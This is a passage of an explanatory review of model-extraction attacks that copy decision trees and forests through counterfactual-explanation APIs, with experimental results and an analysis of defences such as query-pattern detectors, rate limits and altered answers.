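| COMPAS | Criminal defendants | 5,278 | 5 |
| Credit Card | Defaults on card payments | 29,623 | 14 |
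| German Credit | Credit applicants | 1,000 | 19 |
| Student Performance | School students | 395 | 43 |

For each dataset, the experiments used 40 decision trees, covering eight depth settings (a maximum of 4 to 10, or no maximum) with five random seeds each. The trees were then pruned to remove branches that add little accuracy. Pruning can make trees with different depth limits nearly identical, so the 40 targets may vary less than their depth settings do. The experiments also used 25 random forests, all trained on COMPAS, with 5, 25, 50, 75 or 100 trees and five seeds for each size.

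TRA explored regions in breadth-first order, with OCEAN as its oracle. Against single trees, CF and DualCF had a budget of 50 queries per node in the target, or 5,050 queries for a tree with 101 nodes. A real attacker wouldn't know the number of nodes, but the budget only determines where the curve ends, because neither attack uses it to choose queries. Against forests, both attacks had 3,000 queries. PathFinding, which works only on single trees, located thresholds to within $10^{-5}$, which takes about 17 queries per binary search on a feature that runs from 0 to 1.

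Khouna and colleagues tested CF and DualCF with three kinds of surrogate: a small neural network, a model of the target's type with default settings, and a model of the target's type with the target's own settings, such as its maximum depth. The neural network always did worst, which they attribute to tree surrogates having boundaries parallel to the axes, as the targets do. Using the target's settings gave no advantage over the defaults and sometimes slowed the surrogate's progress towards very high fidelity. This may be because a depth limit that is enough for the target is too tight for a surrogate that learns from different data and places its splits less efficiently.

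They also tried two sources of counterfactuals, OCEAN and the rougher method DiCE. They kept the combination that worked best for the main comparison, a surrogate of the target's type trained on DiCE's counterfactuals. This favours the older attacks a little, because a real attacker can't choose how the service computes its counterfactuals.

Khouna and colleagues measured fidelity after every 20 queries on $n=3{,}000$ uniform points and averaged it over the $N$ targets:

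$$\bar F(q)=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mathbf 1\big[\hat f_{i,q}(x_j)=f_i(x_j)\big].$$

Here $\hat f_{i,q}$ is the surrogate for target $f_i$ after $q$ queries. They also measured fidelity on test data and found the same trends.

### Results on single trees

On all five datasets, TRA's average curve was above those of CF and DualCF at every number of queries, and TRA reached perfect fidelity with orders of magnitude fewer queries. Khouna and colleagues published these curves only as plots, so they give no exact figure for TRA's lead after, say, 100 queries.

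The curves also combine targets of very different sizes. Suppose that after 100 queries TRA has finished 30 of the 40 trees, with 100% fidelity, and has 80% fidelity on each of the other ten. The average is then 95%, although no single copy has that fidelity. An attacker has one target and doesn't know whether it is among the easy ones, so the average is of little use for judging how bad an interruption could be. For CF and DualCF, small trees also have smaller budgets, and the formula doesn't specify how a target counts towards the average once its budget has run out.

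TRA usually needed orders of magnitude fewer queries than PathFinding to make a complete copy. Its advantage was smaller for large trees on Adult and Student Performance, the datasets with the most features. Khouna and colleagues don't explain this, but one possible reason, based on the worst-case analysis, is that TRA may have to find the same threshold again in many regions, and more often when there are more features. PathFinding describes one leaf at a time, so the number of queries it needs depends more on how many leaves the tree has.

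The two attacks also receive different kinds of answers: TRA gets a counterfactual that may take a solver several seconds to compute, while PathFinding gets only a label and an identifier for the leaf. The number of queries therefore fairly measures how long each attack needs access, but not how much work it requires from the service.

### Results on random forests

Khouna and colleagues give exact numbers for forests. The following table shows averages over five forests of each size, including TRA's results with the heuristic oracle that searches training records and random points.

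| Trees in forest | Nodes | Queries by TRA, with OCEAN | Queries by TRA, with heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 487 | 73.6 | 74.2 |
| 25 | 4,569 | 138.8 | 140.0 |
| 50 | 9,151 | 147.6 | 149.2 |
| 75 | 7,317 | 95.2 | 95.2 |
| 100 | 18,369 | 129.6 | 130.4 |

Every run of TRA ended with a fidelity of 1.00 on both uniform points and test data. After 3,000 queries, CF also reached 1.00 on both with either source of counterfactuals, as did DualCF with OCEAN. DualCF with DiCE reached 0.99 to 1.00 on uniform points and 0.98 to 0.99 on test data.

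The final copies are therefore almost equally good, and the attacks differ mainly in how many queries they used. TRA used between 1/41 and 1/20 of the 3,000 queries that the other attacks had. But Khouna and colleagues chose 3,000 arbitrarily, to give the older attacks enough time to converge, and those attacks may have come close to a fidelity of 1.00 much earlier. The plotted curves are better evidence, and they show TRA reaching perfect fidelity significantly faster.

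TRA is also proven to be exact, whereas a fidelity that rounds to 1.00 can include a few errors. Even a surrogate that agrees with the target on all 3,000 random points could disagree on about 0.1% of the input space.

The older attacks look better on COMPAS than they might on other datasets, because COMPAS has so few possible inputs. If there are 20,000, as estimated earlier, 3,000 queries that each return one counterfactual could cover up to 30% of them. Many of the test inputs would then also be in the surrogate's training data, which makes it easy for the surrogate to score well.

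The small targets also limit what the forest experiments can show about interrupting TRA. Its unfinished copies are measured every 20 queries, so an average run produces only three readings on a five-tree forest and seven on a 50-tree forest before it ends.

### Why bigger forests need few extra queries

Across the 25 forests, Khouna and colleagues estimate that the number of queries grows roughly with the number of nodes to the power of 0.38:

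$$Q\propto(\text{nodes})^{0.38}.$$

Doubling the number of nodes would then raise the number of queries by 30%, and ten times as many nodes would need 2.4 times as many queries. They attribute this to large forests containing many trees that repeat each other, so a much smaller tree can represent the same function.

For example, if the lender from the first section expands its forest from three trees to 100 using the same three thresholds, the forest has over 30 times as many nodes but still only six cells. TRA needs at most 11 queries for either forest.

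TRA's copies are small enough to confirm that the COMPAS forests are highly redundant. Each query examines one region, which becomes a branching point or a leaf of the copy, so the copy has exactly one node per query if every counterfactual changes a single feature. On average, forests of 100 trees had 18,369 nodes and their copies had about 130, or somewhat more if some counterfactuals changed several features.

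The exponent is much less certain. Fitting the same kind of curve to the five averages in the table gives about 0.16 instead of 0.38. The estimates can differ because averaging removes the variation among forests of the same size. For example, the forests of 75 trees had fewer nodes on average than those of 50 trees and needed about a third fewer queries, probably because pruning removed more of their branches. Five forests per size are too few to average out such differences.

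The exponent may not apply to other datasets either. COMPAS has only yes-or-no and whole-number features, so once a forest uses most of the available thresholds, further trees can add few new ones. With continuous features, each tree can place its thresholds slightly differently because it learns from a different sample, so the number of cells may keep growing. Khouna and colleagues could have checked this on Adult or Credit Card, but they didn't test forests on those datasets.

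### Why rough counterfactuals can beat optimal ones

CF and DualCF usually did better with DiCE's counterfactuals than with OCEAN's, although OCEAN's are the closest possible. Khouna and colleagues attribute this to the diversity of DiCE's counterfactuals, which are more spread out and don't all lie next to a boundary.

For CF, the boundary shift described earlier offers a more precise explanation. Suppose a query is at distance $d$ from the boundary and its counterfactual lies a distance $o$ beyond it. A surrogate that draws its boundary halfway between the two points misses the true one by

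$$\frac{|d-o|}{2}.$$

An optimal counterfactual has $o$ close to zero, which gives the earlier error of $d/2$. For the refused applicant with an income of 10, a rough counterfactual with an income of 45 would put the threshold at 27.5 instead of 20, much closer to the true 30. Overshooting the boundary reduces the error as long as $o$ is less than $2d$, and increases it beyond that.

DualCF avoids most of this shift, so diversity must explain more of the difference there. For example, the lender that also refuses everyone with an income above 95 approves an applicant with an income of 60 and a debt of 20. The nearest refusal is 30 away, at an income of 30, and the refused high earners begin 35 away. An optimal oracle always returns the threshold at 30 for this applicant, but a rough one may sometimes return an income of 97 and reveal the other boundary.

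Rough counterfactuals aren't always better. On COMPAS, their advantage became very small or reversed after enough queries, and the only forest surrogates that fell short of 1.00 were trained on DiCE's counterfactuals. This fits the explanation for CF, because the shift shrinks as more queries happen to land near the boundary. Khouna and colleagues conclude that optimal counterfactuals help only an attack that uses the fact that they are optimal. TRA does this by cutting exactly where the counterfactual lies.

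Even TRA sometimes had better early fidelity with the heuristic oracle than with OCEAN. Khouna and colleagues again suggest diversity as the likely reason. An invented target shows how a farther boundary can be more useful than a nearer one. It has a single feature from 0 to 1 and returns B up to 0.40 and from 0.52 to 0.54, and A everywhere else.

The first query is at 0.50 and has label A. OCEAN returns the nearest boundary, at 0.52, so TRA labels everything below it A and everything above it B, which gives a fidelity of 0.14. If the oracle returns the boundary at 0.40 instead, TRA labels everything below 0.40 B and the rest A. This surrogate is wrong only on the narrow strip of B just above 0.52, so its fidelity is 0.98.

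The heuristic would probably find the better boundary. A random point labelled B lies below 0.40 about 95% of the time, because that region is 20 times as wide as the strip. The search then moves from this point towards the query and stops at 0.40. When the heuristic uses training records, it favours regions that contain many records. In both cases, the first cuts tend to separate large regions, while the nearest boundary may belong to a region of any size.

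But this early advantage depends on the target's training data and on label queries that seem to be missing from the totals. On their conference slides, Khouna and colleagues link the success TRA has with non-optimal counterfactuals to "practical APIs". That is optimistic for this kind of oracle.

Counterfactuals from common methods can be too rough for TRA to use directly. *RECAST* (Zhao, Krieger and colleagues, 2026) looked at the scores a target gave to counterfactuals from several such methods. Many scores were well above the 0.5 threshold, which means the counterfactuals had gone past the boundary. One cause is that some features can't change, so the others have to change more.

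RECAST, their own method, doesn't try to locate the boundary. It builds a typical distribution of inputs for each label and moves it part of the way towards the counterfactuals. Let $A$ be the squared distance between the counterfactuals and the inputs with label $c$, and $B$ the squared distance between the counterfactuals and the inputs with the other label. The weight of the counterfactuals for label $c$ is then

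$$\lambda_c=\frac{B}{A+2B}.$$

RECAST never gives counterfactuals more than half of the total weight, so it depends less than CF on how far each one overshoots. However, it cannot produce an exact copy, whereas TRA can.

### What the experiments leave open

Khouna and colleagues didn't include a surrogate trained on labels alone. CF and DualCF both receive counterfactuals, and PathFinding receives leaf identifiers, so the experiments don't show how much of TRA's lead comes from the counterfactuals and how much from the way TRA uses them.

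*Cutpurse* replaces the components of AUTOLYCUS, an attack based on LIME and SHAP explanations, one at a time on six datasets and five types of target. Choosing features by their importance in the explanation had no systematic advantage over choosing them at random. Using the boundaries of LIME's feature ranges raised fidelity by up to 41 points on continuous features, but an attacker who calculated similar boundaries from their own data did about as well. LIME's default boundaries are quantiles of a background dataset and don't depend on the target.

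This result doesn't carry over to TRA, because an optimal counterfactual lies on one of the target's own thresholds, which an attacker can't calculate from data alone. But an attacker with labels could find many of the thresholds by binary search, and nobody seems to have compared TRA's fidelity curve with that of such an attack.

It is also an open question whether a deployed service would offer such an oracle, since Khouna and colleagues ran theirs themselves and could restrict it to any region. *Cutpurse* calls this an assumption "rarely satisfied by deployed XAI APIs", meaning the interfaces through which services offer explanations. Speed is another concern, because Khouna, Ferry and Vidal (2026) write in a later paper, *Counterfactual Maps*, that mixed-integer methods, which include OCEAN, don't scale to interactive use.

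Slow answers would hardly stop an attacker. At a minute per answer, which is about OCEAN's slowest median in the earlier solver comparison, 130 queries take just over two hours. But customers may not want to wait a minute for an explanation, so a provider may prefer a faster method with weaker guarantees.

Zhao and colleagues raise a different objection. They consider methods that recover the boundary inapplicable when there are few queries and counterfactuals only for refused applicants, because very different boundaries can fit the same answers. Their argument concerns an attacker or auditor with a fixed collection of answers, whereas TRA chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

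Their comparison of methods nevertheless lists TRA as able to work with explanations for refusals only, which doesn't fit the algorithm as Khouna and colleagues describe it. If the centre of a region is an approved applicant and the service doesn't explain approvals, TRA can neither cut the region nor close it. The attacker would first have to find a refused applicant in the region, and if there is none, the attacker usually can't prove that from labels alone.

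As of October 2026, no independent group seems to have published a rerun of the experiments or a new study based on the code, which Khouna and colleagues released as Tree-Extractor under a licence that lets anyone use and change it. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a survey, credits the attack with "strong anytime behavior", but this closely follows the wording of the original abstract and adds no new evidence.

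The most useful rerun for an attacker with an unknown budget would compare exploration orders. All the published curves for TRA use breadth-first order, so there is no experimental evidence on whether largest-first or data-weighted order gives better unfinished copies of real trees. The comparison would only require changing which open region TRA takes next. Plotting each target separately would also show how much individual targets differ from the average curves.

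## What can the owner do when every query improves the copy?

An owner who cuts off an attacker after $q$ queries can't take back the answers already given, so the attacker keeps a surrogate with fidelity $F_D(q)$. The lower this fidelity is at the cut-off, the better the defence. Research on defences more often reports the detection rate, which is the share of attacks that a detector notices, but this rate can be 100% even if every attacker has a good copy by the time they are detected.

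If the attacker had planned $N$ queries, the cut-off prevents this share of the gain in fidelity:

$$\frac{F_D(N)-F_D(q)}{F_D(N)-F_D(0)}.$$

Here $F_D(0)$ is the fidelity of a guess made without any queries. In the invented example from the first section, attack A reached 80% fidelity after 100 queries and attack B reached 55%, and both reached 100% after 1,000. If guessing gives 50%, an alarm that stops the attack at query 100 prevents 40% of attack A's gain over guessing and 90% of attack B's. Recording both cases only as "attack prevented" would hide this difference.

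### Distances between queries

Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, built a detector that compares each customer's queries with one another:

1. For each new query, the detector measures the distance to the nearest stored query from the same customer with the same label.
2. It collects these distances. An ordinary customer's distances roughly follow a bell curve. Many attackers create inputs by altering earlier ones in fixed steps, so the same few distances keep recurring.
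3. Once it has more than 100 distances, the detector removes outliers and computes the Shapiro–Wilk statistic $W$, which is near 1 for a bell curve and lower for other shapes.
4. If $W$ falls below a threshold set by the owner, the detector raises an alarm.

Juuti and colleagues tested this on a classifier for handwritten digits and one for German traffic signs. They replayed the queries of several attacks in their original order. JBDA, an older attack, and JBRAND, their own improvement on it, both start with ten real images per label and then send altered ones. COLOR is a variant that changes the images' colours. Most alarms came soon after the switch to altered images, so the fidelity the copy reached with real images alone is a fair estimate of its fidelity at the alarm.

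| Target | Attack | Queries before the alarm | Fidelity around then | Fidelity after more than 100,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | JBDA | 120 | 40.0% | 95.1% |
| Digits | JBRAND | 130–140 | 82.9% | 97.9% |
| Traffic signs | JBDA | 430 | 4.8% | 16.9% |
| Traffic signs | JBRAND | 440, or missed | 32.0% | 47.6% |
| Traffic signs | COLOR | 440–550 | 32.0% | 62.5% |

The detector stopped JBRAND on digits after about 0.14% of its planned queries, but by then the attacker already had 83% of the possible gain in fidelity over random guessing, which gives about 10% with ten digits.

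JBDA also started with 100 real digits but had only 40% at the same stage. Most of the difference must come from how the two attackers trained their surrogates. An attacker who keeps the answers can retrain on them years later with a better method, so the owner should estimate $F_D(q)$ with the best known training method, though even that estimate may turn out too low.

The alarm did more to limit reconnaissance. Juuti and colleagues also used each surrogate to design images that would make the target return a particular wrong label. In the JBRAND attack on digits, 6.5% of these images worked when made with the surrogate from around the time of the alarm, compared with 39.3% when made with the surrogate from the full attack.

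A late alarm isn't always harmful either. The detector needed more than 5,000 queries to flag an attack by Tramèr and colleagues, but that attack reached only 6.3% fidelity on digits after 102,400 queries.

A strict threshold can also flag honest customers. At the strictest setting for traffic signs, the detector caught JBRAND, but it raised many false alarms for a simulated car that photographed the same sign repeatedly as it approached.

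### How hard the queries are to classify

HODA, the detector that Sadeghzadeh and colleagues propose, measures how hard each query is to classify instead of comparing queries with one another. The owner saves several versions of a neural network while training it. An image is easy if even the early versions give it its final label, and hard if the label keeps changing until late in training. Photos like those in the training data are mostly easy, while photos from other collections and artificially altered ones are mostly harder.

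For each customer, HODA counts how many queries fall at each level of hardness. After a fixed number of queries, it compares this histogram $H_u$ with the normal one, $H_n$, using

$$1-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(H_n,H_u)}{\sigma_{H_n}\sigma_{H_u}},$$

which is one minus their correlation. To set the threshold, the owner draws 40,000 random sequences of normal images and takes the largest distance among them. No examples of attacks are necessary.

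Sadeghzadeh and colleagues simulated 10,000 honest customers and 10,000 attackers for each attack on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and ran PRADA on the same task. The last column covers Knockoff Nets, an attack that sends unaltered photos from other public collections.

| Detector | Queries seen | JBDA and JBRAND detected | Knockoff Nets detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRADA | 100 | 0% | 0% |
| PRADA | 500 | 94–97% | 2–4% |
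| HODA, 11 versions | 50 | 100% | More than 99% |
| HODA, 11 versions | 100 | 100% | 100% |

*D-ADD* (2025), a paper on another defence, also finds that PRADA is insensitive to Knockoff Nets. Attackers using Knockoff Nets don't space their queries artificially, so the distances between queries show no unusual pattern for PRADA to detect.

HODA's figure of 100 queries does not always show how early it would detect an attack, because each simulated attacker's 100 queries were a random sample from all 50,000 queries of the attack. This makes no difference for Knockoff Nets, which picks its photos at random anyway. But JBDA and JBRAND start with 500 real CIFAR-10 images in these experiments, so the first 100 queries of an actual attack would look normal. For these two attacks, the test shows only that HODA can recognise 100 queries sampled from the whole attack.

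Sadeghzadeh and colleagues measured the accuracy of Knockoff Nets copies at the cut-off. Copies trained on 100 answers averaged 17.1% or 17.8%, depending on the photo collection, while full attacks without a cut-off reached 79.9% and 78.9%. This is a much better result for the owner than PRADA's on digits.

The safety of HODA's delay depends on the attacker training a network from scratch on those 100 answers. An attacker who also has many suitable unlabelled images could build a much better copy, as Jagielski and colleagues found with MixMatch. HODA is meant for attackers who have few such images or none, so a delay that is safe against them can be far too long against an attacker who has many.

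HODA wrongly flagged about 0.02% of honest customers in the main test. With a million customers and ten attackers, that would mean about 200 false alarms and ten real ones. When the simulated customers sent photos of the same kinds of objects from a different collection, the rate rose to 5.27%, or about 53,000 people in a million. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues report that a higher threshold brings this rate close to zero with almost no loss in detection. But an owner would have to choose the threshold without knowing what future customers will send.

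### A small forest is finished before the first check

PRADA runs its first check after just over 100 queries, and HODA in its standard setting flags or clears an account at 100. TRA needed an average of about 74 queries to copy and verify a five-tree COMPAS forest. Both detectors would therefore miss a typical attack on such a forest, however well they recognise its queries, because the attack would end about 26 queries before the first check.

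The worst-case formula shows how general the problem is. If a target uses two features with six split levels each, TRA never needs more than

$$2\times7\times7-1=97$$

queries. For the 100-tree COMPAS forests, which took about 130 on average, an alarm at query 100 would come when the attacker had already made around three quarters of them. The attacker would lose some closed regions and perhaps a little fidelity.

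The owner can check earlier, but less reliably. When HODA checked after 50 queries instead of 100, its detection rate for Knockoff Nets on a classifier with 100 labels fell from 100% to about 90%. Against TRA on a small forest, even a check after 50 queries would come late.

This comparison only concerns the delay, because it sets image detectors against an attack on tabular data. Neither paper tested tree models or queries for counterfactuals. PRADA could run on tabular data if the owner chose a suitable distance, and it might well flag TRA's regularly placed centres. HODA needs saved stages of training. An ordinary decision tree has none, but the owner of a boosted ensemble could instead compare its labels after 10, 20 and 30 trees.

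### Making each query cost more

A rate limit makes the attacker take longer to reach a given fidelity, though the number of queries needed stays the same. The delay helps if the model changes in the meantime. If an account gets $L$ answers a day and the owner replaces the model every $R$ days, the attacker gets at most $LR$ answers from one version, enough for a surrogate with fidelity $F_D(LR)$.

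If the owner allows ten explanations a day and replaces the model every 30 days, the attacker gets 300 explanations per model, more than the average needed to copy any of the COMPAS forests. At two a day the attacker gets 60, fewer than the 74 needed for a five-tree forest but probably enough for a very good unfinished copy. If the new model agrees with the old one on most inputs, most of the old answers also remain correct.

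A refused applicant may need only a few counterfactual explanations. A lender could therefore allow thousands of ordinary predictions but limit counterfactuals to, for example, five per application without much harm to applicants. Khouna and colleagues suggest three protections on their conference slides: rate-limiting the oracle, restricting regions, and auditing queries. They give no specific limits and report no test results for any of the three.

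*Proof-of-work* makes the customer's computer solve a puzzle before the service returns an answer. The puzzle takes a lot of computing to solve and very little to check. The owner can set harder puzzles for accounts whose queries reveal more about the model.

How much the puzzles slow an attack depends on how many queries it needs. If each puzzle takes one minute on one computer, the 20 million queries of DFME, the generator-based attack from the second section, would take 38 years, or two weeks on 1,000 computers. On one computer, the 100,000 queries of E³ would take 69 days, and TRA's 130 queries would take just over two hours. An honest business with 10,000 requests a day would need seven computers running constantly, so a puzzle hard enough to trouble an attacker using TRA would drive away the best customers first.

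### Changing the answers

The mildest defence adds noise to the returned probabilities without changing the most likely label. As *D-ADD* points out, an attacker can ignore the probabilities and keep only the label, so this defence can't protect the model better than an interface that returns only labels.

The effect of returning only labels varies between experiments. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues found that on CIFAR-10 it lowered the fidelity of Knockoff Nets from 81.4% to 68.0% with one photo collection and from 80.2% to 72.4% with another. Juuti and colleagues found almost no effect on fidelity for digits and traffic signs. Withholding probabilities would not hinder TRA, which never uses them.

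The owner can also answer queries with a group of deliberately different models, which tend to agree on normal inputs and disagree on unusual ones. Sadeghzadeh and colleagues quote results for one such defence, EDM, which lowered the accuracy of a copy made with Knockoff Nets from 85.4% to 68.5% on CIFAR-10. EDM works from the first query and doesn't require the owner to recognise an attacker, but it leaves the attacker with a much better copy than cutting them off early would.

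Mori, Nitanda and Takeda (2021), in *BODAME*, replace the whole model. Customers and attackers both query a substitute $g$, and the true model $f$ stays private. Let $Q$ be the distribution of customers' inputs, $P$ the distribution of the attacker's, and $h_g$ the copy that the attacker would train on answers from $g$. With $\ell$ measuring the difference between two outputs, the owner looks for the substitute that solves

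$$\max_g\ \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),h_g(x))\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{x\sim Q}\big[\ell(f(x),g(x))\big]\le\varepsilon.$$

The substitute must give customers nearly correct answers while misleading anyone who trains on them. To calculate $h_g$, the owner must know a lot about the attacker, including their inputs, type of model and training procedure. Mori and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stronger assumption than earlier defences require.

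The approach provably fails if the attacker's queries cover the same region as the customers' and the attacker's type of model can represent the substitute $g$. The attacker can then copy $g$ exactly in that region, and since $g$ is within $\varepsilon$ of the true model for customers, the copy is too. If customers and the attacker query separate ranges of a single feature, the owner can make $g$ as misleading as they like in the attacker's range.

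The experiments fit this pattern. In one, the customers' images were the digits 0 to 2 and the attacker's were 7 to 9. The substitute classified 98.47% of the customers' images correctly, versus 99.05% for the true model, and the attacker's copy lost about 20 percentage points of accuracy. The protection was weaker when the two sets of digits were more alike. In a test on wine ratings, new queries from the same distribution as the attacker's original ones didn't undo the protection, so the owner doesn't have to recalculate the substitute for every query.

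The lender's substitute could give false answers about combinations of income and debt that no real applicant has. TRA places its queries by geometry, so many would fall among these combinations, and the copy's uniform fidelity would drop. Its test fidelity would hardly change, so a thief would lose little. If an applicant with such a combination does turn up, the lender gives that person the wrong decision.

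### Robust and private counterfactuals

A *robust counterfactual* stays valid after small changes, so it lies some margin beyond the boundary. For linear targets, Otto and colleagues find that robust counterfactuals double the number of queries needed when the service uses a distance whose balls have flat sides, such as the sum of the changes. With 50 features, the number rises from 51 to about 102.

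Their result doesn't cover trees, but the lender's classifier shows what could happen to TRA. Suppose every counterfactual must lie at least 2 beyond the boundary. TRA then cuts at a debt of 62 instead of 60 and at an income of 28 instead of 30. After five queries, the service has reported no robust counterfactual in any of the three regions, so the attacker believes the copy is exact. It is wrong in two narrow strips that cover 2.6% of the square.

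The attacker therefore no longer has proof that a region has only one label, but the copy still has a uniform fidelity of 97.4%. A response of "no counterfactual" now means only that the region contains no other label with enough room around it.

Because of the margin, an applicant who follows the advice and reaches an income of 32 will probably still qualify if their pay varies slightly or the lender retrains its model. But the lender will tell an applicant who can earn at most 31 that no rise within their reach would help, although 31 is enough to qualify.

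*Private counterfactuals* are usually meant to protect the people in the data. Some services return a real record as the counterfactual, which can expose another person's data. Otto and colleagues cite work that anonymises such records, which makes the explanations somewhat worse. If the lender returned "an income between 30 and 40" instead of one customer's exact income, it would protect that customer and also reveal the threshold less precisely. But a truthful "no counterfactual" would still let an attacker close regions. Khouna and colleagues leave the effect of such methods on extraction to future work, so an owner shouldn't assume that protecting the people in the data also protects the model.

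### Restricting regions

If the owner never reports that a region contains no counterfactual, the attacker can still build the surrogate but can't prove that it is equivalent to the original classifier. In the unit-square example, the attacker would still have a perfect copy after two queries, but the certified share would stay at zero.

Refusing small regions has a similar effect. If the service rejects any region narrower than 0.1, an attacker copying the one-feature target with thresholds at 0.03, 0.08, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.60 can still make six of the original 11 queries. These reveal every threshold except 0.03 and certify the two wide intervals above 0.20. The restriction lowers the certified share by 20 points, to 0.80, but uniform fidelity by only 3 points, to 0.97. It therefore hinders someone who needs to know how the target treats one particular applicant more than someone who only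 wants a usable copy.

Removing the choice of region altogether would do more, because a nearby boundary could then hide a more distant one indefinitely.

Applicants would also lose something, because limits on the search keep the advice realistic and an honest "no" can save someone from spending a year trying to qualify. Hiding that answer denies the attacker a proof but gives the applicant false hope.

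A lender could keep both the limits and the honest "no" by explaining only applications that people have submitted. TRA needs answers about the centres of its regions, and few of these would match a real applicant. The drawback is that applicants could not test invented cases, such as a different job or a smaller loan. I think this is a smaller loss than false or missing explanations, though a lender that advertises a public calculator may disagree.

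### Auditing what an account has learnt

Kesarwani and colleagues designed an early detector for decision trees. As Juuti and colleagues describe it, the detector records each customer's requests, calculates how much of the input space they cover, and raises an alarm when this exceeds a threshold. It therefore tracks the attacker's progress rather than suspicious habits, and it doesn't have to wait for 100 queries. Juuti and colleagues object that an honest customer's requests may also cover a large area, and that nobody had measured how often this would cause false alarms.

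An owner can audit more directly by using the answers already sent to each account to track its fidelity curve. This takes almost no computing for TRA. The owner could then stop giving an account explanations at a chosen fidelity, such as 90%, instead of after a fixed number of queries.

The audit has to measure fidelity rather than the certified share. In the unit-square example, an alarm set for when the attacker had certified half the space would sound after the fourth query, two queries after the copy became perfect. An alarm set at 90% fidelity would also sound too late, after the second query had already made the copy perfect. To stop in time, the owner would have to calculate what each answer would reveal before sending it.

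Even then, a mortgage broker with several hundred real clients could reach the same fidelity without trying to copy anything. The owner would have to refuse explanations to some of those clients or accept that the broker could build a copy.
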